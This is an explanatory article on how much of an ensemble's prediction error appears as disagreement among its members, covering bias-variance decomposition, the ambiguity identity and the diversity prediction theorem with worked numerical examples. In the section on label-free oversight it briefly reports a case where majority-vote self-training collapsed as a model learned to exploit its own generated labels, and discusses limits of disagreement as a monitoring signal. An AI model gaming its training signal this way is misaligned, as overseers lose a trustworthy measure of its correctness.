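# How much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement among its members

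## Ensembles and the parts of a prediction error

In statistics and machine learning, an ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, whose answers to the same input are combined into one. If M members give the numbers f_1 to f_M, the combined answer is usually their mean, f̄ = (f_1 + … + f_M)/M. If they give categories or short texts, it is usually the most common answer. The combined answer is often better than a typical member's, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

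Errors can cancel only if the members differ. One way to make them differ is to vary the training data. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), Hansen and Salamon proposed in 1990 to train several neural networks on different subsets of the data. Bagging, a later method, gives each member its own random resample of the data, while boosting builds the members one after another and trains each new one to focus on the examples that earlier members got wrong. Neural networks also start from random weights, and changing the random seed is often enough to make two networks err on partly different inputs. Members can also be different models altogether, as in *Wrong Together*, where Zerhoudi (2026) put the same survey questions to six language models from four families.

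Language models allow a method that takes less computation. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may give several different answers if asked the same question ten times. Those ten answers can serve as an ensemble. Returning the most frequent answer is called self-consistency. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this reliably beats taking a single answer.

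### Why disagreement attracts people who have no answer key

Measuring a prediction's error requires a label, which is the known right answer to an example, but measuring how far apart the members' predictions are requires only the predictions. If a question has exactly one right answer and two members answer it differently, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing anything about the subject.

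People who supervise AI systems have a particular reason to want such a signal. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, observe that language models become harder for humans to evaluate and supervise as they grow more capable, so developers increasingly hand the checking to other models. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey ways of training a model when human judgment cannot keep up with its output. One technique draws many answers to a question from the model, treats the majority answer as correct, and rewards the model for every answer that matches. Training a model on its own agreement can work. *Consensus as Privileged Context*, which uses a different method, reports gains of up to twelve percentage points in single-answer accuracy on competition mathematics and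 graduate-level science questions. But the majority can be wrong, and Yang and colleagues cite a case in which majority-vote training first improved a model and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the labels it had generated itself.

A second model can also help detect confident errors, where the first model puts high probability on a wrong answer and its own uncertainty therefore gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026) study these errors in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. In their example, a small model dates the entry of the United States into the Second World War to 1942. A second model reads this answer and assigns the token "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer for checking. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's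 own uncertainty did, though neither did so very well (0.73 against 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed that runs many models on the same application, treats disagreement as strong evidence that something deserves a look, but agreement as only weak evidence of correctness, because the models share training data and defaults. Even disagreement need not mean an error, since a task may have several acceptable outputs. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) shows how weak the evidence from agreement can be. It posed financial questions to models from two families in many altered versions. Of all the wrong answers, 60% came from cases where consistency across the versions was 0.8 or higher, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer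 every time. These percentages come from only four financial datasets and may well be different elsewhere.

### Squared loss, 0/1 loss and three sources of error

Measuring how much of an error shows up as disagreement requires a way to score errors. The standard score for numerical predictions is squared loss, (f − y)², where f is the prediction and y is the target, the value that actually occurs. A prediction that misses by 4 has sixteen times the loss of one that misses by 1. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard score is 0/1 loss, which is 1 if the answer differs from the target and 0 if it matches. Its average over many questions is the error rate.

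Expected squared loss splits exactly into three parts. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) gives the classical statement for neural networks. For a fixed input, the target may still vary, because the input does not determine it completely. The best possible prediction under squared loss is the target's mean given the input, y*. The variance of the target around y* is the noise, v. No function of the input can predict this variation, so no model can have an expected squared error below v at that input.

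The prediction varies too. A model trained on a different random sample of data would have answered differently, so f has its own distribution over the training sets that might have come up. Two quantities describe it:

- the bias, b = E[f] − y*, is the distance between the expected prediction and the best possible answer;
- the variance, s² = E[(f − E[f])²], is the spread of predictions around their own expected value.

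E is the average over the random draws. The randomness can come from the data or, as Wood and colleagues point out, from anything else random in how the model is produced, such as its starting weights.

The decomposition takes a few lines. The error f − y is the sum of three pieces: the deviation of the prediction from its mean, f − E[f]; the bias b; and the deviation of the target, y* − y. Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products vanish on average, because both deviations have mean zero and the draw of a new target is independent of the draw that produced the model. What remains is

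E[(f − y)²] = v + b² + s²,

or, in words, expected squared error equals noise plus squared bias plus variance.

Suppose parcels on a certain route take 9 or 11 days with equal probability, and no information available at dispatch helps predict which. The best possible prediction is 10 days, and the noise is v = 1. A model predicts 11 days if trained on one batch of past records and 15 if trained on another, and the two batches are equally likely. Its expected prediction is 13, so b = 3, and its variance is s² = 4. The formula gives 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. The four equally likely combinations of prediction and delivery time have squared errors of 4, 0, 36 and 16, which also average 14.

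Geman and colleagues examined the trade-off between the last two terms. One of their examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by averaging the recorded outcomes of the k training examples most similar to the new input. With k = 1, the prediction copies a single example and changes a good deal from one training set to the next, so variance is high and bias is usually low. With k equal to the size of the training set, the prediction is the overall average for every input. That average hardly changes between large training sets, so the variance almost disappears, but the bias is large wherever the truth depends on the input. An ensemble of such predictors, each with its own large training set, would agree almost perfectly and be wrong together on most inputs, so low variance, though desirable, is not evidence that a model is right.

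For 0/1 loss the simple sum no longer holds, as Wood and colleagues note. Suppose there is no noise, the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers B in 60% of training runs and A in the other 40%. Its expected loss is 0.6. The natural counterpart of bias is the loss of the model's most common answer, which is 1, since B is wrong. The natural counterpart of variance is how often the model departs from its most common answer, which is 0.4. These add up to 1.4, more than any error rate can be. The sum is too high because each departure from B gives the right answer and so lowers the loss. Researchers have proposed various replacements, which either give up the simple addition or let the variance term depend on the right answer, which makes that term unusable when the right answer is unknown.

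### The target seen from behind

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates what is visible without labels. Four teams of five people go to a shooting arcade. Each team shares one rifle, and each person fires once. Team A's shots cluster at the bullseye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C's shots scatter widely around the centre, and Team D's scatter widely around a point away from it.

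From the back of the targets, an observer can see the holes but not the bullseye. The observer can still see that Teams C and D are scattered and Teams A and B are not, and can measure the scatter exactly as well as from the front, but cannot tell Team A from Team B. Kahneman and colleagues apply this to human judgment. When physicians give different diagnoses for the same patient, one can study the disagreement without ever learning what the patient has. In an ensemble, the members' predictions are the holes and the target value is the bullseye.

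They call the scatter of the shots noise, but it belongs with variance in the decomposition above. Noise in the statistical sense would be a bullseye that moves after the shots are fired, and that can't be seen from the back of the target either.

Variance is the visible part of the error and bias the hidden part only if the members vary independently of one another, a condition the picture leaves out. Suppose the arcade's staff knock the gunsight to a new random position every evening. On any one evening the five shots land close together, somewhere off-centre. Over many evenings the clusters scatter evenly around the bullseye, so there is no bias, only variance. But that variance moves all five shots together, so somebody who sees one evening's target from behind sees a tight cluster, just as with a permanently bent sight.

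The same thing happens in the parcel example if all five members train on the same batch of records and differ only in their random seeds, and the seed makes no difference. Then all five predict 11 days, or all five predict 15, depending on the batch. Each member's variance is still 4, but the disagreement is zero. To see this variance, one would have to gather fresh records and train the ensemble again, and most users have only one ensemble and one set of answers. Textbook diagrams can mislead on this point because their dots usually stand for models that each had their own training set, while members of a real ensemble often have much more in common.

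### Two questions about disagreement

The phrase "disagreement reveals error" can refer to two questions. The first is how much of the members' total squared error consists of differences between them. The second is how well disagreement predicts error, meaning whether sorting the inputs by how much the members disagree puts the bad answers at the top.

The share of an ensemble's error that shows up as disagreement among its members does not determine how well that disagreement identifies the biased inputs. Suppose a large ensemble has independent members and is tested on 100 inputs with no noise. If the variance is 4 on every input and ten inputs also have a bias of 3, a member's average squared error is 4.9, of which 4, or 82%, is visible as disagreement. But the disagreement is the same on every input, so it doesn't show which ten are biased. If the variance is instead 0.1 on the ten biased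 inputs and 0.01 on the others, disagreement makes up only about 2% of the total error, but sorting the inputs by it finds all ten.

Real ensembles can resemble the second case more than one might expect. Zerhoudi compared six language models' estimates of survey answers with real responses to 60 questions in 12 countries. Of the variance in the models' errors, 58% was common to all six and therefore absent from their disagreement. Even so, when one combined estimate missed by more than ten percentage points and another did not, the models disagreed more on the worse one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The combined estimate's error is by construction the part that the models share, so their estimates must have tended to vary more where that shared error was larger. Why that happens, and when it can be relied on, are empirical questions. How much error shows up as disagreement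 is better understood, at least for squared loss, where an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 shows that disagreement exactly equals the gap between the members' average error and the error of their mean.

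## Ambiguity: how disagreement enters squared error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave the name ambiguity to the mean squared distance of the members from their average on one input. They showed that

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_i − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_i − f̄)²,

where Σ means adding up over the M members. The left side is the ensemble error, which is the squared error of the combined answer. On the right stand the average member error and the ambiguity. So ensemble error equals average member error minus ambiguity.

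This holds on every input, for any set of predictions and any value of y. The members need not be independent, and their predictions need not even be sensible. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who weighs a group of experts and treats their weights as forecasts of the oil price. The equation would still hold for those forecasts.

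### The proof, and where the label goes

Take one member's error and insert the ensemble's answer in the middle:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring gives two squares and a cross term:

(f_i − y)² = (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f̄ − y)(f_i − f̄).

Now average over the members. The left side becomes the average member error, and (f_i − f̄)² becomes the ambiguity. The ensemble error (f̄ − y)² is the same number for every member, so averaging leaves it alone. In the cross term, 2(f̄ − y) is also the same for every member and comes out of the sum, which leaves

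2(f̄ − y) · (1/M) Σ (f_i − f̄).

The average of the f_i is f̄ by definition, so the differences f_i − f̄ average to zero and the cross term vanishes. Average member error therefore equals ensemble error plus ambiguity, which is the identity rearranged. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) repeats these steps for a weighted average. The weights must sum to one for the cross term to vanish.

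The ambiguity has no y in it, which is obvious from its formula. It is less obvious why the difference between two errors that both depend on y should be free of y. For a single member it isn't:

(f_i − y)² − (f̄ − y)² = f_i² − f̄² − 2y(f_i − f̄).

The y² terms cancel, but y still multiplies the member's deviation from the mean, so whether a particular member does better than the ensemble depends on the true value y. The deviations average to zero over all members, so the term containing y disappears from the average.

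The proof resembles the one for the bias-variance decomposition, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) describes the identity as a rearranged special case of that decomposition, in which the average is over a finite set of models instead of possible training sets. Unlike variance, ambiguity can be measured without retraining, but it depends only on differences between the predictions of these particular members. Adding 5 to every prediction doesn't change it, and neither does changing y.

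### The same three answers with two different truths

Suppose three members predict 8, 10 and 15. Their mean is 11, their deviations from it are −3, −1 and 4, and the ambiguity is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67. This calculation doesn't use the true value. Now suppose the true value is either 12 or 20.

| | Truth is 12 | Truth is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' squared errors | 16, 4, 9 | 144, 100, 25 |
| Average member error | 9.67 | 89.67 |
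| Ambiguity | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Ensemble error | 1 | 81 |
| Ambiguity as a share of average member error | 90% | 10% |

The predictions are the same in both columns, so they can't distinguish the two cases. They are enough to compute the ambiguity, which is the numerator of the visible share, but computing the denominator also requires the label.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that the identity is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, the three predictions form one point in space, (8, 10, 15). The closest point with three equal coordinates is (11, 11, 11), and the line joining these two points meets the line of equal coordinates at a right angle. The truth also lies on the line of equal coordinates, at (12, 12, 12) or (20, 20, 20). When the truth is 12, the squares of the triangle's two shorter sides are 26 and 3, and the square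 of the hypotenuse is 29. Dividing by three gives the numbers in the table. Moving the truth along the line changes the hypotenuse and one side, but not the side from (8, 10, 15) to (11, 11, 11), which represents disagreement.

Even without a label, the ambiguity gives a lower bound on the average member error. Ensemble error can't be negative, so the average member error is at least 8.67 whatever the true value is, and exactly 8.67 if the true value is 11. The ambiguity gives no upper bound. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that an input with large ambiguity always has a large average member error, but low ambiguity does not imply low error. If all three members had predicted 11, the lower bound would be zero, but the error would still be 81 if the true value were 20.

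They also expected strongly biased ensembles to show little ambiguity, reasoning that such networks compute very similar functions. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the identity. When the true value is 20, all three members are far too low, yet they differ by as much as 7.

### Averaging has already removed the ambiguity

The ambiguity is subtracted from the average member error, so the disagreement a user sees is not part of the ensemble's remaining error. With truth 12, the mean has a squared error of 1, and none of that is disagreement. The ambiguity of 8.67 is the average reduction in squared error from using the mean instead of a member picked at random. With truth 20, the reduction is again 8.67, and an error of 81 remains. The 90% and 10% of the error that show up as disagreement are therefore percentages of the average member error.

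Because of the minus sign, more disagreement lowers ensemble error if the average member error stays fixed, but both terms depend on the same predictions, so a change that increases disagreement can also raise the average member error. If the truth stays at 12 and the prediction of 8 becomes 2, the ambiguity more than triples, to 28.67, but the average member error rises to 37.67, and the ensemble error goes from 1 to 9. If the 8 stays and the 15 becomes 18, ambiguity and average member error both become 18.67, and the ensemble error falls to 0. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, correctly states that ensemble error falls only if ambiguity rises by more than the average member error does.

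The same caution applies to a recent use of the identity with language models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) averages models' probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions and ranks each model by how much worse the next-best team is without it. It treats this ranking as the empirical counterpart of each model's contribution to diversity. But removing a model also changes the average member error, so a model could be hard to replace because it is accurate.

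In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) trained ensembles to minimise the average member error minus a fraction κ of the ambiguity. At κ = 0, training pulls each member towards the target separately. At κ = 1, the objective is the ensemble error itself, and every member gets the same push. In the example with truth 12, the mean is one unit too low, so κ = 1 would push all three predictions up, including the 15, which is already too high. κ = 0 would pull the 15 down. Brown and colleagues showed that an existing method, negative correlation learning, amounts to choosing a point between these extremes, and they reported significant improvements over simple ensembles. The method needs the target at every step because useful disagreement can't be distinguished from harmful disagreement without it.

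### What the 1994 paper did with unlabelled data

Krogh and Vedelsby valued the identity mainly because inputs are often easier to obtain than labels. With enough unlabelled inputs, one can estimate an ensemble's ambiguity to any desired precision. Labels are needed only to estimate the errors of the individual members.

Krogh and Vedelsby combined this with cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held out from its training. Testing an ensemble directly requires holding out the same examples from every member, but they held out different examples for each. They trained five small neural networks on a square wave, a function that jumps between two levels, using 200 labelled examples. In one setting, each network trained on 160 examples and was tested on the other 40. With no overlap between the test sets, every example trains four networks and tests the fifth.

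The average of the five test errors estimates the average member error, and subtracting the ambiguity gives an estimate of the ensemble's error. This estimate agreed well with the error measured on 1,000 random inputs. The method saves labels, but the average member error still has to be estimated from the 200 labelled examples. If those held-out examples were unlike the inputs on which people later used the ensemble, that estimate could be badly off, and no amount of unlabelled data would correct it.

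They had also conjectured that giving the networks different training sets would increase the ambiguity by more than it increased the members' errors. The evidence was weak. Holding out 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as holding out none, and in other set-ups the relation between the number held out and the ensemble error took "almost any form".

A related use was choosing each member's weight in the average. At the best weights, a member's error minus its squared distance from the ensemble is the same for every member with nonzero weight. A relatively inaccurate member can therefore keep some weight if it differs enough from the rest, while one that is too inaccurate or too similar to the others gets none. The distances are estimated from unlabelled inputs and the members' errors from held-out labels. In the square-wave experiment, these weights clearly reduced the ensemble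 error, and they would have reduced it further if the members' errors had been known exactly.

The remaining use was active learning, in which the learner selects which examples to have labeled. Krogh and Vedelsby started an ensemble with a single example, generated 800 random inputs at each step, and obtained the label of the one with the largest ambiguity. This gave significantly lower error than adding random examples, and less variation between repeated runs. The members' average error at an input is at least as large as the ambiguity there, so where they disagree widely, a label is likely to be useful for training. The learner can choose the input without knowing its label. However, the method doesn't favor inputs on which all members give the same wrong answer, because the ambiguity there is zero. In their plot of the square wave, error and ambiguity rose and fell together fairly closely,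 though not perfectly. They could check this only because they knew the function.

### Squared loss and the arithmetic mean

Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work, although this form of it requires both squared loss and the arithmetic mean. The three predictions show how it fails if either is missing.

Suppose the ensemble returns the median, 10, and the truth is 12. The average squared error of the members is still 9.67, and their mean squared distance from 10 is (4 + 0 + 25)/3, also 9.67. Subtracting one from the other gives an ensemble error of zero, but the median's actual squared error is 4. The subtraction fails because deviations from the median don't generally sum to zero, so the cross term remains. The median can still be the more accurate forecast. For the forecasts in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast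 economic indicators* (2022), the median missed by 19% on average and the mean by 20%.

If the ensemble still predicts the mean but errors are scored by their absolute size instead of their square, the saving from averaging depends on the truth as well as the predictions. When the truth is 12, the members miss by 4, 2 and 3, an average of 3, and the ensemble misses by 1, so averaging saves 2. When the truth is 20, they miss by 12, 10 and 5, an average of 9, and the ensemble also misses by 9, so averaging saves nothing. The predictions are the same in both cases, so no measure of disagreement computed from them alone could equal the saving in both.

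Averaging makes some scores worse. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* describes a professor who tells the class that they all missed the answer in the same direction, then deducts from each student's grade the square root of the size of the miss. If the true answer is 20, the members' penalties under this rule average 2.95, while the ensemble's is 3. Averaging does well under squared loss because it avoids large misses, which squared loss penalizes heavily. Identities of the same form exist for a family of other losses, the Bregman divergences. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), Bregman divergences are the only losses with such an identity when the combined answer is the arithmetic mean.

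### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the identity the diversity prediction theorem and writes it as crowd error = average error − diversity. He uses it to argue that groups reason better when their members think differently. The identity does imply that if two groups have the same average error, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean, but the condition of equal average error is easy to forget.

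*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* quotes a lecture in which Page says that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. But under the equation, a crowd is badly wrong whenever its average error far exceeds its diversity, however large that diversity is. If the truth is 20, members who say 1, 11 and 21 have an ensemble error of 81 despite an ambiguity of 66.67, and members who say 8, 10 and 15 have the same ensemble error. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against picking the most diverse group because its average error must be higher too.

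The theorem also doesn't imply that a crowd is accurate. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked over a hundred students in São Paulo to guess each of three quantities. The mean guess was 1.8% too low for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% too low for the number of candies in a jar and 28.4% too low for the number of pages in a book. The spreads they report imply that disagreement made up about 99% of the average squared error for the strip, 82% for the candies and 45% for the book. The spread alone would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the mean, because the students disagreed less about the book than about the candies, relative to the mean guess, yet their mean for the book was further off.

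The mean of a crowd's forecasts can have a smaller squared error than its members have on average and still be less accurate than most of them. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined 8,650 sets of forecasts by professional economists. The mean was better than most of the individual forecasts in 66.8% of the sets and better than all of them in 1.7%. In one set of 39 forecasters, about 85% did better than the mean. Four of the others had made wild forecasts, which raised the average squared error well above that of the mean forecast. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias, the mean beat most members in 99.8% of the sets. The identity holds for both groups, so the difference must come from the economists' shared errors.

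In those forecasts, larger spreads for nominal gross domestic product also went with larger errors of the mean, with a correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. This contradicts the idea that diverse crowds are more accurate, but it is compatible with the identity because the average individual error grew along with the spread. Nobre and Fontanari had found almost no relation for the candies, but they compared random subgroups answering one question, which can't show whether harder questions produce more disagreement.

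Finally, disagreement can disappear without any improvement in the combined answer. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the identity before and after people influence one another, and finds that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in the variance of opinion. If the truth is 20 and the members who said 8, 10 and 15 talk it over and all settle on 11, their average squared error falls from 89.67 to 81. They still miss by 9 on average, as does their mean, but none of their error now shows up as disagreement.

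## How much of the expected error can appear as disagreement

For the members who predicted 8, 10 and 15, disagreement made up 90% of the average member error if the truth was 12 and 10% if it was 20. Each percentage applies to one set of predictions and one outcome. Finding the share to expect requires averaging over everything random: the training data, the starting weights and the noise in the target. Diversity is the ambiguity averaged over the random draws that produce the members.

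Five models now forecast how long the parcels take to arrive. Deliveries still take 9 or 11 days with equal probability, so the best prediction is 10 days and the noise v is 1.

- All five tend to forecast two days too many, so the bias b is 2 and b² is 4.
- All five train on the same batch of past records. Depending on the batch, all their forecasts move up by one day or down by one day, with equal probability.
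- Each model has its own random seed, which moves only that model's forecast, by two days up or down.

The batch contributes 1 to a member's variance and the seed contributes 4, so s² = 5. The covariance of two members is the expected product of their deviations from their own expected predictions. Here it is 1, because the two members share only the batch. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so r = 1/5 = 0.2.

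A single member's expected error is v + b² + s² = 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The five members' mean has a smaller error, and there are two standard ways to break that error down.

### Variance and covariance

Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the expected error of an ensemble through bias, variance, covariance and noise. With the notation used here, their result is

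E[(f̄ − y)²] = v + (average bias)² + (1/M) · (average variance) + (1 − 1/M) · (average covariance),

where the average covariance runs over all pairs of different members.

The derivation treats the mean f̄ as a single predictor with its own bias and variance. Its bias is the average of the members' biases. Its variance is the expected square of the members' average deviation. Expanding that square gives M² products, each divided by M². M of the products are squares of one member's deviation, and their expected values are variances. The other M(M − 1) multiply the deviations of two different members, and their expected values are covariances. The average variance therefore has weight 1/M, and the average covariance has weight 1 − 1/M. For the parcels, the ensemble error is 1 + 4 + 5/5 + 0.8 · 1 = 6.8.

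The two weights imply that, as members are added, the part of the error that comes from their separate variances shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but the part that comes from covariance remains unless the covariances are very small. Meir had already pointed this out in *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*. Brown and colleagues trace an equivalent formula to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. An investor who spreads money over many companies removes most of the risk peculiar to each company, but not the risk that the whole market falls.

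The covariance form shows which errors survive averaging. It is less helpful to someone with one ensemble and no labels, because covariance depends on how far each member is from its own expected prediction, which is unknown unless they retrain the members many times.

### Variance minus diversity

The main theorem of Wood and colleagues replaces the covariance with a quantity that a single ensemble does give evidence about. For squared loss,

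E[(f̄ − y)²] = v + (average squared bias) + (average variance) − diversity.

The proof starts by averaging the ambiguity identity over the random draws, which shows that expected ensemble error equals expected average member error minus diversity. Applying the ordinary bias-variance decomposition to each member then splits the average member error into noise, squared bias and variance. The theorem covers every loss that has an additive bias-variance decomposition, if the ensemble combines its members in the way that suits the loss. Wood and colleagues call b² "bias" rather than "squared bias" because the square is specific to squared loss.

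For the parcels, the ambiguity depends only on how many of the five seeds push their forecasts up and how many push them down. It is 3.84 for a three-two split, 2.56 for a four-one split and zero if all five go the same way. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, 20 have a three-two split, 10 have a four-one split and 2 are unanimous, so the average ambiguity is 3.2. The ensemble error is therefore 1 + 4 + 5 − 3.2, which is again 6.8.

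The two decompositions reach the same total but count the variance differently. Ueda and Nakano count only the variance left in the mean, which is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Wood and colleagues count the members' full variance of 5 and then subtract the 3.2 that averaging removed. Diversity has a minus sign because the average member error includes deviations that cancel when the members are combined.

It follows that, for members of one kind,

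diversity = average variance − variance of the mean.

The variance of the mean can't be negative, so diversity can't exceed the average variance. (This limit doesn't hold if members have different expected predictions, as members of different kinds can, because those differences add to their disagreement.) Diversity reaches the limit only if the members' deviations always cancel, so that the mean never varies. For five members with equal variances, this requires a correlation of r = −0.25. With independent members, diversity approaches the limit as their number grows but never reaches it.

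Brown and colleagues derived the exact link between the two decompositions, in which the members' variance contributes to both the average member error and the diversity. If the variance of each parcel model doubles to s² = 10 while r stays at 0.2, diversity doubles to 6.4, but the average member error rises from 10 to 15 and the ensemble error rises from 6.8 to 8.6. The covariance also doubles, from 1 to 2, so it is not simply the negative of diversity.

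### The visible share

For squared loss, the ambiguity equals half the average squared difference between two members, taken over all M² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. For the predictions 8, 10 and 15, the differences are 2, 5 and 7. Their squares add up to 78, or 156 with both orders counted. Dividing 156 by the nine pairs and halving the result gives 8.67, the ambiguity found earlier.

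Now consider the difference f_i − f_j between two members that have the same bias, variance and correlation. The bias is in both predictions and drops out. Whatever random variation moves both members together also drops out. The noise was never there, since the target doesn't occur in the expression. The expected squared difference is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2(1 − r)s².

Of the M² pairs, M consist of a member and itself and contribute nothing. Averaging over all pairs and halving gives

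diversity = (1 − 1/M)(1 − r)s².

Wood and colleagues conjecture that comparisons of pairs alone can't express diversity for the general family of losses they study. For squared loss, at least, they can. Dividing by the average member error gives the visible share:

visible share = (1 − 1/M)(1 − r)s² / (v + b² + s²).

For the parcels, this is 0.8 · 0.8 · 5 / 10 = 32%. The variance has a part shared by all members, rs² = 1, and a part separate to each member, (1 − r)s² = 4. Only the separate part can produce disagreement.

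| Source of error | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared variance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate variance | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Adding members helps less and less. Two parcel models would show 20% of their error as disagreement, five show 32%, and twenty would show 38%. With unlimited members the factor 1 − 1/M becomes 1, and the visible share approaches

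(1 − r)s² / (v + b² + s²),

which is 40% here. The other 60% would be invisible to an observer with a million such models.

Noise and squared bias lower this limit by adding to the error without adding to the disagreement. Without the noise, the limit for the parcels would be 4/9, or 44%. Without the bias, it would be 4/6, or 67%. Correlation also lowers the limit, by reducing the disagreement without changing the average member error. With r = 0 the limit would be 50%, and with r = 0.8 it would be 10%. At r = 1 none of the error would appear as disagreement, even if the members had no bias.

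A larger variance raises the limit, but it also raises the ensemble's own error. With s² = 20 and everything else unchanged, 64% of the error would appear as disagreement in an ensemble of unlimited size, up from 40%. The ensemble's own error would rise from 6 to 9, because the shared variance would increase from 1 to 4. So one can't rank ensembles by the share of error that appears as disagreement, because that share rises when the members become less biased and also when they become more erratic.

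Linear regression offers a cleaner example, since Meir calculated its bias and variance exactly for large problems. Suppose the true relation is linear and there are more training examples than input variables. Least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training data, then has only one solution. Members that all train on the full data are therefore identical, so r = 1 and the visible share is zero. They have no bias, and by Meir's formula their variance is the noise variance divided by α − 1, where α is the number of examples per input variable. With a noise variance of 1 and six examples per variable, the variance is 0.2, so the expected error, including the noise, is 1.2 for each member and for the ensemble.

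Training each member on a separate portion of the data can make part of that error appear as disagreement. The values in the table come from Meir's formula, with the noise added to each error.

| Training data | Average member error | Diversity | Visible share | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets all of it | 1.20 | 0 | 0% | 1.20 |
| Two members get half each | 1.50 | 0.25 | 17% | 1.25 |
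| Three members get a third each | 2.00 | 0.67 | 33% | 1.33 |

Splitting the data makes the members' deviations independent, so they begin to disagree. It also leaves each member with fewer examples, and in this case that raises the error more than averaging lowers it. Meir found the opposite for small and noisy data sets, where an ensemble trained on separate portions can beat any single least-squares model trained on all the data. More of the error can show up as disagreement whether splitting raises or lowers the total error.

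### What remains after averaging

The share is the diversity divided by the average member error, not by the 6.8 that remains after averaging. Dividing by 6.8 gives 3.2/6.8 = 47%, which has no useful meaning because averaging has already removed the 3.2 from the 6.8. With no noise, bias or correlation, the same calculation would divide a diversity of 4 by an ensemble error of 1 and give a "share" of 400%.

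The ensemble's error of 6.8 includes 0.8 of separate variance that five members are too few to cancel. The disagreement gives an estimate of this part. The diversity is (1 − 1/M) times the separate variance, so dividing the diversity by M − 1 gives the separate variance divided by M, which here is 3.2/4 = 0.8. This is the square of the standard error of a mean. More members would remove this 0.8, about 12% of the ensemble's error, and leave the other 6 unchanged.

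The estimate depends on the assumption about r that the members' deviations are independent apart from a component common to all of them. Nothing in the predictions guarantees this. If three of the five parcel models had used the same seed by accident, the separate variance left in the ensemble error would be 1.76. Diversity would be 2.24, and dividing it by four would give only 0.56, because the calculation would treat the five forecasts as independent draws when there were only three.

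Even if the assumption holds, the estimated part shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows. With twenty members it is 0.2 out of 6.2, or 3%, and with a hundred it is 0.04 out of 6.04, under 1%. Diversity has grown to 3.96 by then, so the members disagree slightly more than before, but their disagreement measures almost none of the combined forecast's error.

### What one set of outputs can't determine

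We can't estimate all of b, v and r from the predictions alone, so we can't calculate the visible share without labels. The predictions don't determine the noise or the bias, because the same predictions are compatible with different true values, as in the earlier example with 8, 10 and 15.

The correlation is the least obvious case, because it describes how the members vary and one might expect their outputs to show it. But differences between members reveal only the product (1 − r)s², and many combinations of r and s² give the same product:

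| Correlation r | Variance s² | Diversity, five members | Average member error | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 13 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 3.2 | 45 | 7% |

Noise is still 1 and squared bias is still 4 in every row. The shared variance rises from 1 to 4 to 36, but it can't be seen in any single ensemble because the shared error shifts all the members' predictions together and changes only from one ensemble to the next.

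Here r is the correlation between models' deviations over repeated training at a fixed input, so more inputs don't solve the problem. With forecasts for a thousand routes, one could calculate how strongly two models' predictions correlate across routes, but that correlation would mostly reflect what both models have correctly learned. If some routes take 3 days and others take 30, any two competent models' predictions will correlate almost perfectly across routes, even if their deviations are independent.

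With enough labels, one can measure the average member error directly and divide the diversity by it, which gives the visible share without knowing r. One can also multiply two members' errors on each input and average the products. For the parcels, the expected product is v + b² + rs² = 6, because both errors contain the same noise, bias and shared variance. Dividing this by the average member error gives 0.6, and one minus 0.6 is the 40% limit for unlimited members. Two models whose errors are reported as "60% common" may therefore have deviations with a correlation of only 0.2. One can't determine from the labels alone how much of the 6 is noise, bias or shared variance.

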